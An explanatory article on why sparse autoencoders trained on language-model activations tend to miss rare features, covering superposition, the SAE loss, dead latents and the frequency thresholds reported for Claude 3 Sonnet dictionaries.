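# Why Sparse Autoencoders Miss Rare Features

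## Sparse autoencoders, latents and how often they fire

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few entries from a very long list. Ideally, each entry stands for something a person can name, such as Arabic script, the Golden Gate Bridge or a bug in a piece of code. SAEs are a common tool in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how neural networks work internally. Subjects that come up often in text usually get their own entry, but rare subjects often don't, even when the larger model can answer questions about them.

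### Activations and features

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation vector, which later layers use in their computations. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) studied a one-layer model whose activation vectors have 512 entries. Single entries were hard to interpret on their own. For example, one responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

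Researchers usually look for directions instead. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the view that most SAE work assumes, in which a feature is a direction in the space of activation vectors. When a feature is active on a token, its direction is added to the token's vector, scaled by how strongly the feature is active, so the vector is a weighted sum of the active directions. The standard example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". Whether everything in a model takes this form is still an open question, and some features may need several dimensions each.

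A space of 512 dimensions can represent more than 512 features if the features are rare, even though it has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand, in which two features share a single number. The first feature adds 1 to the number when it is active, and the second subtracts 1. A positive value then means the first feature is active, and a negative value means the second is. This fails only when both are active on the same token and cancel to zero. If each is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the other, that happens on one token in 10,000. Giving the number to the first feature alone would lose the second on one token in 100.

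Elhage and colleagues found the same tradeoff in trained networks. They trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. It stored only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time, but when the features were rarely active, it stored more than two in overlapping directions, which they call superposition. The overlaps can be slight in spaces with many dimensions. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial activations, puts the typical overlap between two random directions in D dimensions on the order of 1/√D. That is about 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction.

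### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The job of an SAE is to undo this packing without knowing the feature directions in advance. It has two layers, and the units between them are its latents. Each latent has an encoder, which sets how strongly the latent fires on a given token, and a decoder direction, which the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from the company Anthropic. In their version, latent i fires on an activation vector x with strength

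$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights and a learned bias, and ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The decoder then adds up the directions $d_i$ of all the latents that fired, plus a fixed vector b:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these numbers to lower the loss, averaged over tokens:

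$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the latents that fire. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error. The penalty includes the length of each decoder direction, $\|d_i\|$, because otherwise training could halve every firing strength and double every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Newer designs replace the ReLU or the penalty with other ways of keeping the number of active latents low, but they keep the two-layer structure.

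To show the arithmetic, this invented example uses activation vectors with three entries and an SAE with four latents, so there are more latents than dimensions. The token is "copper" in a chemistry textbook, and its vector is (3.1, 1.2, 1.6). For simplicity, each latent's encoder weights equal its decoder direction, every encoder bias is −0.1, and the decoder's fixed vector is zero.

| Latent | Direction | Direction · vector | Firing strength |
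|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry text | (1, 0, 0) | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Metals | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Cookery | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0 |
| Legal text | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | −2.82 | 0 |

Two latents fire. The reconstruction is 3.0 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.9 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3.0, 1.14, 1.52), which misses the true vector by (0.1, 0.06, 0.08). The squared error is 0.02. With λ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × (3.0 + 1.9) = 0.49, and the loss is 0.51.

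If we delete the metals latent, the reconstruction shrinks to (3.0, 0, 0). The residual, the part of the activation that the reconstruction leaves out, is (0.1, 1.2, 1.6), which is almost exactly the metals direction at strength 2. The squared error rises to 4.01 and the loss to 4.31. The feature is still in the model's activation, but the SAE has no latent to represent it.

When a real dictionary has no dedicated latent for a concept, meaning one that fires specifically for it, other latents may still carry some information about the concept into the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out, for example, that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for New York State would together pick out New York City.

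Both Anthropic papers call the latents themselves "features", which makes it hard to describe a feature of the model that has no latent.

### Counting what fires

The number of latents in an SAE is its dictionary size, or width. Researchers choose it before training, and it does not by itself show how many features the model has. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In all three, the average number of latents active on a token was below 300. This average is called the L0, after the mathematical name for a count of nonzero entries. In the largest dictionary, it is less than 0.001% of the latents.

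A latent's firing frequency is the share of tokens on which it is active at all, however weakly. The frequencies of all the latents in a dictionary add up to its L0, so the average frequency is the L0 divided by the number of latents. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 32,768 latents, of which 16 fire on each token, so the average latent fires on one token in 2,048. Individual frequencies vary widely. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes latents that several studies found active on more than 10%, or even more than 50%, of tokens. A few of these account for a good part of the L0, so the typical latent fires far less often than the average.

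Some latents never seem to fire. Templeton and colleagues call a latent dead if it doesn't fire over a sample of 10 million tokens. By that test, roughly 65% of the latents in their largest dictionary were dead at the end of training, which left about 12 million alive. But the test can't distinguish a broken latent from one that responds to something extremely rare. If a working latent fires on an average of one token in 100 million, and its firings are independent, it will stay silent through a sample of 10 million tokens about nine times in ten. The length of the sample, which differs between studies, therefore determines how rarely a latent can fire before it is likely to be counted as dead.

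### The Zipf distribution

Words in a large body of text roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the nth most common word occurs about 1/n times as often as the most common one. The law also describes many other collections, and it produces a very long tail of rare items. The figures in the table are for a hypothetical set of a million items that follow the law exactly, where each token is an occurrence of one item.

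| Rank of item | Occurs once in | Occurrences in a billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 tokens | 69 million |
| 10 | 144 tokens | 6.9 million |
| 1,000 | 14,400 tokens | 69,000 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 million tokens | 690 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 million tokens | 69 |

The 1,000 most common items account for 52% of all the text, while the 900,000 least common, nine tenths of the inventory, account for 16%. An SAE could therefore reconstruct most of its input quite well even if it had no latent for the great majority of items.

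It is less certain that the features inside a model follow this pattern. Clavié and colleagues recently found some support for it, in that the latents of their SAEs appear across a document collection with approximately Zipfian frequencies, much as words do. However, their models were built for text retrieval, and they counted latents, so their counts omit any feature without a latent. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, use a more general form in which the frequency of the ith feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. Setting α to 0 gives Zipf's law. With α at 0.5, a value they use in a simulation, the millionth feature is about 32 times rarer than the hundred-thousandth, compared with 10 times rarer under Zipf's law. They say that the true distribution is unknown.

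### Three frequencies that are easy to confuse

"Rare" can describe a concept in text, a feature in the model or a latent in the dictionary, and the numbers need not agree.

A concept is something a person can name, and researchers measure its frequency by counting how often the name appears in text. Templeton and colleagues counted chemical elements by searching for each name with a space on either side. This search counts the verb "lead" as well as the metal, and it misses "copper" before a comma and mentions of copper in languages that use a different word. Such counts take little effort and anyone can repeat them, but they measure how often a spelling appears, which can differ from how often the concept does.

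The frequency of a feature is the share of tokens on which the model's own direction for it is active. Michaud and colleagues define it as the probability that the feature is nonzero. Measuring it requires knowing the direction, which is what the SAE is meant to find. Indirect evidence suggests that a feature's frequency can differ considerably from a count of words. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge fires strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Russian. If the latent tracks a feature of the model, that feature is active on many tokens that a search for the English name would miss.

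A latent's firing frequency is the easiest of these to measure, since it only requires running the SAE over text. But a latent can fire where its supposed concept is absent and fail to fire where the concept is present. Bricken and colleagues found both errors in a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. Most of the stray firings were weak. Only 25% of the tokens with the faintest activations were Arabic, compared with 98% of those with strong activations. The latent also failed to fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different latent fired instead.

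Those two percentages also limit how often the latent could have fired. Even if it fired on every Arabic token, it was active on at most 0.16% of all tokens (0.13 divided by 0.81). This limit is close to the frequency of Arabic script itself, so here the concept's frequency and the latent's could serve as fairly good estimates of each other. But an alphabet is about the easiest case. The gap could be much wider for a concept that text can express in many ways, or one that several latents share.

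### What goes missing

Trained dictionaries leave things out. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when Templeton and colleagues asked it to, but in their largest dictionary they found latents for only about 60% of them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested for omissions on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by taking latents one at a time from a dictionary of 1,536 and adding them to a dictionary of 768. Latents that resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions, so they supplied information it lacked. Latents that closely resembled existing ones tended to make the reconstructions worse, because the same information was now included twice.

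Neither result explains why sparse autoencoders would miss rare features in particular. But in Claude 3 Sonnet they did, and a concept tended to get its own latent only if its frequency in text was above roughly one divided by the number of alive latents.

Several causes could produce this pattern. The dictionary may have too few latents, so that common features use them all and leave none for rare ones. It may have enough latents, but many of them may be dead. The selection rule, which determines which latents may fire on a token, could also be the cause. If it keeps only the strongest signals, it might exclude a rare feature whenever stronger ones are active on the same token. The training text may also contain too few examples of the rare feature. Bricken and colleagues suspected this early on, and used 8 billion activation vectors partly in the hope of capturing rare features. Finally,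 even with enough examples and free latents, learning from rare examples may be so slow that training ends before a latent has learned the feature.

Each cause has a different remedy: a wider dictionary, a way to revive dead latents, another activation rule, more text or a different mix of text, or longer training. Comparing a small dictionary with a large one doesn't separate the causes, because other things usually change along with the size. Templeton and colleagues found that a larger computing budget is best used for both more latents and more training steps. The share of dead latents also rose, from about 2% in their smallest dictionary to 65% in their largest.

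## Claude 3 Sonnet: which chemical elements and cities get a latent

After training their dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues wanted to know how much of the model's knowledge the latents covered, including whether every major city had one. Nobody has a complete list of Sonnet's features to check a dictionary against, so they took lists of named things, such as the chemical elements, looked for a latent for each name, and compared the results with how often the name appears in text.

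They did this for all three of their dictionaries, which they call 1M, 4M and 34M after their approximate sizes. They took the activations from halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. All three dictionaries had the same sparsity coefficient, and each dictionary's reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

### How they looked for a latent

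For each concept, the researchers gave Sonnet a prompt containing it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and found the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. They then had Sonnet explain what each of these latents responds to. A human rater read the explanations and counted the concept as present if one of them gave the concept, or some part of it, as the main thing the latent fires on.

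For example, an explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists, especially Feynman, would just pass, but one that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman would fail.

An example from elsewhere in the paper shows the kind of evidence the rater had. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the strongest latent in the largest dictionary is the one for the bridge itself. The next four respond to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square. Without the first latent, the other four would still narrow down the subject considerably, but a strict rater might well record the Golden Gate Bridge as missing.

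Keeping only the top five latents could also miss some that exist. In another experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The latents for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five that mattered most to the answer, but they ranked only 97th and 70th by how strongly they fired across the prompt. That case is harder because neither name appears in the prompt. A dedicated latent is much more likely to make the top five when the prompt ends with the concept's own name.

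A latent can pass the test and still fire on text unrelated to its concept. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's own automated rating for a typical text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge latent is "irrelevant" to the bridge. The strong activations are on text about the bridge, but they are a minority.

### Counting names

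The test covered chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. The researchers picked concepts that vary widely in how often they appear in text and that can be named by a single word with few other common meanings. They measured the frequencies by searching for the names in text that closely resembled the dictionaries' training data.

Elements that came up often almost always had a latent, and those that came up rarely or not at all had none. In all four categories (elements, cities, animals and foods), larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. The frequency a concept needed to have a latent was roughly the same in each category.

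In each dictionary, a concept was more likely than not to have a latent if its frequency was above a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. Dead latents greatly affect this calculation because their share varies so much, as the table shows.

| Dictionary | Dead | Alive | 1 ÷ alive | Equivalent to once in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 2% | 1.03 million | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.03 million tokens |
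| 4M | 35% | 2.73 million | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 million tokens |
| 34M | 65% | 11.7 million | 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 11.7 million tokens |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many alive latents, so its threshold is about 11 times lower.

The researchers then multiplied every frequency by the number of alive latents in the dictionary and replotted the results. The curves for the three dictionaries now roughly overlapped. For example, a concept that occurs once in 5 million tokens has a rescaled frequency of 0.2 in the smallest dictionary, 0.5 in the middle one and 2.3 in the largest. Since the 50% point is slightly below 1, the concept probably has no latent in the smallest dictionary, may or may not have one in the middle dictionary, and probably has one in the largest.

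Multiplying by the total number of latents, including dead ones, would have put the 50% points at roughly 1.0, 1.5 and 2.9, and the overlap would have been lost. This is fairly good evidence that what matters is the number of latents still working at the end of training, and that widening a dictionary helps much less if most of the added latents die.

The shared curve is S-shaped when frequency is plotted on a logarithmic scale. A concept's chance of having a latent therefore rises gradually with its frequency, so some concepts below the threshold have one and some above it don't. Templeton and colleagues speculate that the pattern may be connected to Zipf's law. Under that law, if latents went to the most common concepts first, a dictionary with ten times as many working latents would reach concepts about ten times rarer.

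A separate check on London boroughs also found incomplete coverage. In the largest dictionary, the researchers found features for only 60% of the boroughs, or about 19 of 32. Sonnet could list all the boroughs and name tens of individual streets in many of them, which the researchers take as a sign that the model contains many more features than they found. This is reasonable evidence, but being able to list a borough doesn't prove that the middle layer has a separate direction for it. The model might store some of this knowledge in other layers, or build it from more general features.

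### What a one-in-a-billion concept would take

If the pattern continues, a dictionary would need about a billion alive latents to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. That is 85 times as many as the largest dictionary had. If 65% of latents still died, it would need nearly 3 billion in total.

It would probably also need much more text. Templeton and colleagues assume that a concept has to occur some fixed number of times, c, in the training data before an SAE learns a latent for it. A dictionary with N alive latents has a threshold of about 1/N, so a concept at the threshold occurs about T/N times in T training tokens. Setting T/N equal to c gives T = c × N, so they conclude that doubling the number of alive latents means doubling the training data.

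Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion tokens for their one-layer model. In that much text, a concept at the threshold of the smallest Claude dictionary would occur about 7,800 times, and one at the threshold of the largest about 680 times. A one-in-a-billion concept would occur about eight times. Reaching 680 occurrences would take 680 billion tokens of training text.

The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. With 85 times as many of each, training would take about 7,000 times as much compute. Templeton and colleagues think it quite likely that they have found orders of magnitude fewer features than Sonnet contains. They say finding all of them, in every layer, would take much more compute than training Sonnet did.

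The step from latents to data assumes that a concept needs a fixed number of examples, which the experiment didn't test. It also seems to conflict with another result. Scaling Monosemanticity found that as the computing budget increased, the ideal number of latents grew somewhat faster than the ideal number of training steps. With that allocation, a concept at the threshold would get fewer examples as the dictionaries grew. The two results may be compatible, because the allocation is chosen to minimize the average loss, and very rare features contribute little to it. But in that case, the best allocation for reducing the loss isn't the best one for learning rare features.

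Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with 5 million to 50 million tokens and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference after 5 million tokens and very close after 25 million. The latents needed more data to settle. In one type of SAE, only 2% of latents closely matched a reference latent after 5 million tokens, compared with 29% after 50 million.

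The 29% is hard to interpret on its own because even two SAEs trained on the same full data can learn different latents. Each comparison also used only one dictionary size, so it can't confirm that the data requirement grows in proportion to the number of features. Still, the result suggests that good reconstruction doesn't reliably indicate that an SAE has had enough data.

### How much the counting method matters

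The name search overcounts mentions of some concepts, such as lead, and undercounts others. These errors blur the curve because they put individual concepts at the wrong frequency.

If an error affected all names about equally, the thresholds would still be inversely proportional to the number of alive latents, and the rescaled curves would still overlap. For example, if the search caught only a third of the true mentions of every concept, all three thresholds would really be three times higher, at nearly 3/N instead of 1/N. The proportional relationship is therefore more trustworthy than the exact figure of 1/N, which depends partly on what the researchers chose to count.

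The count of alive latents may also be too low, because the 10-million-token test can misclassify a very rare latent as dead. This matters most for the largest dictionary. Its threshold is about once in 11.7 million tokens, so a latent that fired at random at that rate would have a 43% chance of not firing in the sample. For a latent at the threshold, the chance would be about 2.5% in the middle dictionary and almost zero in the smallest.

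Some of the 65% may therefore be working latents for very rare things. If a fifth of them were, the largest dictionary would have about 16 million alive latents instead of 11.7 million, and the reciprocal of that number would be 6.2 × 10⁻⁸. The curves would overlap slightly less well, but the overall pattern would not change. The problem is probably smaller than this, because a latent for a concept can also fire on translations and descriptions that the name search misses, which would make the latent easier to detect.

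The result also has limited scope. The four categories contain somewhere between 400 and 800 concepts, all concrete things with one-word names. Sonnet's dictionaries also have latents for sarcasm and for errors in code, and nobody can count those by searching for a word. The relationship comes from one layer of one model and three dictionaries, whose numbers of alive latents differ by up to a factor of 11. The one-in-a-billion estimate extrapolates to a dictionary with 85 times as many alive latents as the largest of these.

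### The model's data or the dictionary's?

Sonnet and the SAEs were trained on very similar mixes of text, so an element that was rare in one training set was also rare in the other. If a rare element has no latent, the SAE may have missed it, or Sonnet may never have formed a clear direction for the SAE to find. Templeton and colleagues say they can't tell how much each contributes.

The model's own training probably plays some part. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) measured how well simple linear functions capture a model's factual knowledge, and used the measurements to predict how often the things involved had appeared in its training data. About 70% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true frequency. Predictions from the model's output probabilities were barely better than a baseline guess. How cleanly a model represents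 something in linear form therefore seems to be related to how often it appeared in the training data, and an SAE can only find directions that the model has.

But Sonnet's training can't explain why the three dictionaries differ, since they were all trained on activations from the same model. If an element has a latent in the largest dictionary and none in the smallest, Sonnet must represent it in a form that an SAE can find, so the smallest dictionary lacks it for some other reason. Sonnet's training could only account for concepts that are missing from all three.

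A commenter on the LessWrong post argues that the dictionary's training data is the deciding factor, and describes training an SAE on chess text and finding only latents about chess. However, the language model had also been fine-tuned on chess, so the example has the same problem as the Claude study. Another participant proposes a cleaner experiment, training SAEs on different mixtures of English and Arabic text to see how much Arabic is needed for an Arabic latent to appear.

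### Concepts that several latents share

Several latents can specify a concept together, as in the New York City example, so the thresholds only describe when a concept gets a dedicated latent, not when the reconstruction loses information about it.

Work on other kinds of data suggests that sharing is common. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested four types of SAE on bird photographs that people had labelled with attributes such as the colour of the underparts. In all four, a group of latents matched an attribute better than the best single latent did. Very few of the photographs show purple underparts, and none of the four images that the method retrieved for that attribute had them. The paper's explanation is that the SAE had too few examples to learn a dedicated latent.

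Comparing scores across dictionaries of different sizes can be misleading. In the same experiments, even untrained SAEs scored steadily higher as the dictionary grew from 128 latents to 4,096, because a larger dictionary is more likely to contain a latent that matches a label by chance. This is probably a smaller problem in the Claude study, because the rater looked at only five latents for each concept, whatever the dictionary size, and an explanation is unlikely to single out a particular chemical element by accident.

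Whether a concept is spread over several latents may depend on the design of the SAE. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compared SAEs that use ReLU, as the Claude dictionaries do, with SAEs that use TopK, which keeps only the few strongest latents. Within the ReLU designs, 13 of 15 concepts scored best with several latents combined. Across both designs, 12 of the 15 scored best with a single TopK latent. If language models behave similarly, some of the elements and cities that the Claude study counts as missing may be spread over several latents, and another design might have given them one each.

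Even a dedicated latent may not fire every time its concept appears. Templeton and colleagues found this hard to measure. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) used SAEs that Google released for its Gemma models to test how reliably latents fire on text similar to what they normally respond to. Average scores were 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of a million. Larger dictionaries still scored lower after the researchers controlled for how often each latent fires.

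In a smaller experiment on GPT-2, *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that as the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 12,288 latents, scores fell from 0.650 to 0.585 for rare features and from 0.998 to 0.956 for common ones. The number of latents allowed to fire on each token also rose, so it isn't clear which change caused the drop. But rare features scored much lower than common ones at both sizes, so a count of dedicated latents may overstate how well rare concepts are covered in practice.

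### Has anyone repeated it?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the name count on another model, and outsiders can't easily repeat it on Sonnet because the model is proprietary. Some later work treats the extrapolation as a finding. For example, *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) cites Templeton and colleagues as having found that capturing rare concepts reliably takes dictionaries on the order of billions of features, although Templeton's team never trained one near that size.

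The closest thing to a replication is Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's test of a more general idea in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). They assume that a model has a fixed set of basic features and that each activation vector is a sum of a few of them. They prove that, under certain conditions, larger dictionaries recover more of these features, starting with the most common. One condition is that the number of active latents suits the data. Another, in the basic version of the theorem, is that any two features sometimes occur separately, because no method could distinguish features that always occur together.

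If this is right, most latents in a small dictionary should reappear in larger ones. Peng and colleagues checked this on two models that turn text into vectors for search and comparison, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in the dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in all five larger sizes.

The LessWrong post contains an apparent counterexample. Its author took 22 safety-related latents that Anthropic had listed for the smallest Claude dictionary and found only seven, in some related form, in the list for the largest. If larger dictionaries kept the smaller dictionaries' concepts and added rarer ones, far more should have carried over. A commenter replied that Anthropic's lists were probably not exhaustive, and gave an 80% chance of finding at least some of the missing latents in the full dictionary. The objection seems fair, because the post compared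 two published selections, whereas Peng and colleagues compared the dictionaries themselves.

Chance also affects which rare concepts get a latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared SAEs that were trained on a small language model, Pythia-160M, and differed only in their random starting point. The latents that fired most often tended to appear in every SAE and those that fired least often in just one, although a fair number of the unshared latents were quite active. This could be one reason the Claude curve rises gradually. A second training run might well have produced latents for a different selection of the elements and cities near the threshold.

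Peng and colleagues also trained dictionaries on five different collections of text using the same model, which comes closer to separating the effect of the dictionary's training data from that of the model's. Between 26% and 59% of features matched, depending on the pair of collections. Their theory predicts that shared features are those common in both collections, so the dictionary's data would influence what it learns even when the model doesn't change. Chance differences between training runs could still explain some of the mismatches.

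All of this supports the idea that dictionaries learn common features first, but the theorem describes the order in which features enter and doesn't predict how rare the last one will be. The three Claude dictionaries are still the only direct evidence for the threshold of one over the number of alive latents.

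## A model of allocation: what a dictionary gains from one more feature

The training loss may explain the threshold in the Claude study. The loss is an average over tokens, so a latent that fires on one token in a million can lower it only slightly, however much it improves the reconstruction of that token. If latents are scarce, using them on common features lowers the loss more. But it isn't obvious that a dictionary with millions of latents is short of them, unless common features can use far more than one each.

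### The gain from a single latent

Suppose a feature is active on a share p of tokens, always with strength a, and its direction is at right angles to everything else in the activation. If no latent represents it, it adds a² to the squared error on each of those tokens. Now suppose a latent has exactly the feature's direction, with length 1, and fires with strength f. The error left over is (a − f)² and the penalty is λf, so the feature adds this much to the loss on a token:

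$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

The best firing strength is f = a − λ/2. Firing at the full strength a would remove all of the error, but the last bit of accuracy costs more in penalty than it saves. At the best strength, the expression equals λa − λ²/4. Subtracting this from a² and multiplying by p gives the latent's gain, averaged over all tokens:

$$p\left(a^2 - \lambda a + \tfrac{\lambda^2}{4}\right) = p\left(a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

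A dictionary gains nothing from a feature weaker than λ/2, however often the feature occurs, because the best latent for it never fires. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the same effect: the SAE underestimates every feature's strength by a constant amount and misses features weaker than that constant.

In the earlier "copper" example, the metals feature had strength 2 and λ was 0.1. Its best firing strength is 1.95, and the gain on each token where it appears is 1.95², or 3.80. The table gives the average gain for three features of that strength.

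| Feature appears on | Added loss without a latent | Gain from a latent |
|---|---|---|
| One token in 100 | 0.04 | 0.038 |
| One token in 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.00038 |
| One token in a million | 0.000004 | 0.0000038 |

If the dictionary has only two latents, the best choice is to leave out the rarest feature, which gives up about 0.01% of the gain three latents would provide. With three or more latents, the best dictionary includes all three features. The rarest adds very little, but a spare latent has no better use.

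The sparsity penalty doesn't change this, because a latent only incurs it on the tokens where it fires. If a latent fires less often, the reduction in reconstruction error and the penalty shrink in the same proportion. Rarity alone is therefore no reason for the best dictionary to omit a feature, although training may take a very long time to learn one that reduces the loss so little.

The comparison also assumes that the features are equally strong. Since the gain grows with the square of the strength, a feature that is 100 times rarer yields the same gain if it is about ten times stronger.

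Overlap between real features is a more serious complication, because it can make a latent fire by mistake. Suppose the latent for the one-in-a-million feature also fires with strength 1 on one unrelated token in 100,000. Each mistake adds 1 to the squared error and 0.1 to the penalty, so the mistakes raise the average loss per token by 0.000011, nearly three times the amount by which the latent lowers it. The same error rate would hardly matter for the feature that appears on one token in 100. Training can raise the latent's threshold to prevent the mistakes, but the latent may then miss weak occurrences of its own feature. Overlap could therefore put rare features at a disadvantage even when the dictionary has spare latents.

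### Dividing latents among many features

Michaud and colleagues ask how the best possible SAE would divide a limited number of latents among a model's features. They adapt their answer from Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), which explains why a neural network's error falls as a power law as the network or its training data grows.

They assume that each feature has its own set of dimensions, at right angles to those of every other feature. They also assume that each latent fires only when one particular feature is active, and that its decoder direction lies within that feature's dimensions. Under these assumptions, the squared errors for different features simply add up, by the Pythagorean theorem, and so do the penalties. The average loss is then

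$$L = \sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $p_i$ is the frequency of feature i, $n_i$ is the number of latents that represent it, and $L_i(n_i)$ is its contribution to the loss on a token where it is active. N is the total number of latents.

Real SAEs violate these assumptions, because features in superposition can't all be at right angles and latents interfere with one another. In feature absorption, for example, a latent for a specific concept takes over part of the role of a more general latent, which then doesn't fire where it should. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge both problems and accept the assumptions as a simplification.

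In the simplest version of the model, every feature is a single direction with strength 1 whenever it is active. An active feature adds 1 to the loss if it has no latent and λ if it has one or more. (The formula for a single latent gives λ − λ²/4, which is almost the same for a small λ.) The best dictionary has one latent for each of the N most common features, so widening it adds features in decreasing order of frequency.

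The total loss then depends on how quickly the frequencies fall. With frequencies proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, as before, the features without latents contribute

$$\sum_{i>N} i^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{N^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

up to a constant. With α at 0.5, for example, a dictionary needs four times as many latents to halve this part of the loss. This matches the power laws that researchers observe when they train real SAEs of increasing size. Zipf's law itself, where α is 0, is an exception. Each tenfold increase in latents would then remove the same amount of loss until the features ran out.

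### When one feature can use many latents

Allocation works differently if some features have several dimensions. Leask and colleagues mention a group of GPT-2 latents whose activations on the names of weekdays form a cycle. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. It reports that the model represents the character count along curves that lie in a few dimensions, and that families of latents divide these curves into pieces. Michaud and colleagues call a multidimensional feature of this kind a "feature manifold" and use "tiling" to mean covering it with many latents.

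Tiling can lower the loss even when a few latents already reconstruct the feature well. If a feature's values lie on a circle of radius 1, four latents pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct every point. But a point at 45 degrees requires two of them to fire at about 0.71 each, which makes the penalty 1.41λ. A fifth latent pointing straight at it would fire at 1, for a penalty of λ. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on such a circle, larger dictionaries reached slightly lower losses, up to dozens of latents, and each latent fired on a shorter arc.

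This saving is small compared with the gain from representing a missing feature, but it applies every time the common feature is active, so the total saving could exceed the gain from adding a latent for a very rare feature.

To see when this happens, Michaud and colleagues assume that a feature's contribution to the loss falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$ as it gets more latents. If β is small, the loss falls slowly and extra latents remain useful for a long time. In the best division, one more latent must save about the same amount on every feature that has any, because otherwise moving a latent from one feature to another would lower the loss. That saving is proportional to $p_i n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$. Setting it equal for all features gives

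$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

If α is smaller than β, then γ is below 1, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to N, and extra latents mostly go to new features.

If β is smaller than α, γ is above 1, and the most common features keep a fixed share of the dictionary however large it gets. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, γ is 1.43. In a very large dictionary, the most common feature alone would take about 34% of the latents, and the ten most common about 71%. The number of features found, D(N), now grows more slowly than the dictionary:

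$$D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

With the same values, the exponent is 0.7, so ten times as many latents yield only five times as many features. The loss still falls as a power law, in proportion to $N^{-\beta}$. A smooth loss curve therefore doesn't show that most of the new latents go to features the dictionary already has.

A single multi-dimensional feature is enough to cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most common feature could use more than one latent, with α at 0.5 and β much smaller. The dictionary used about 97 million of its 100 million latents on that feature and found only 3 million features in all.

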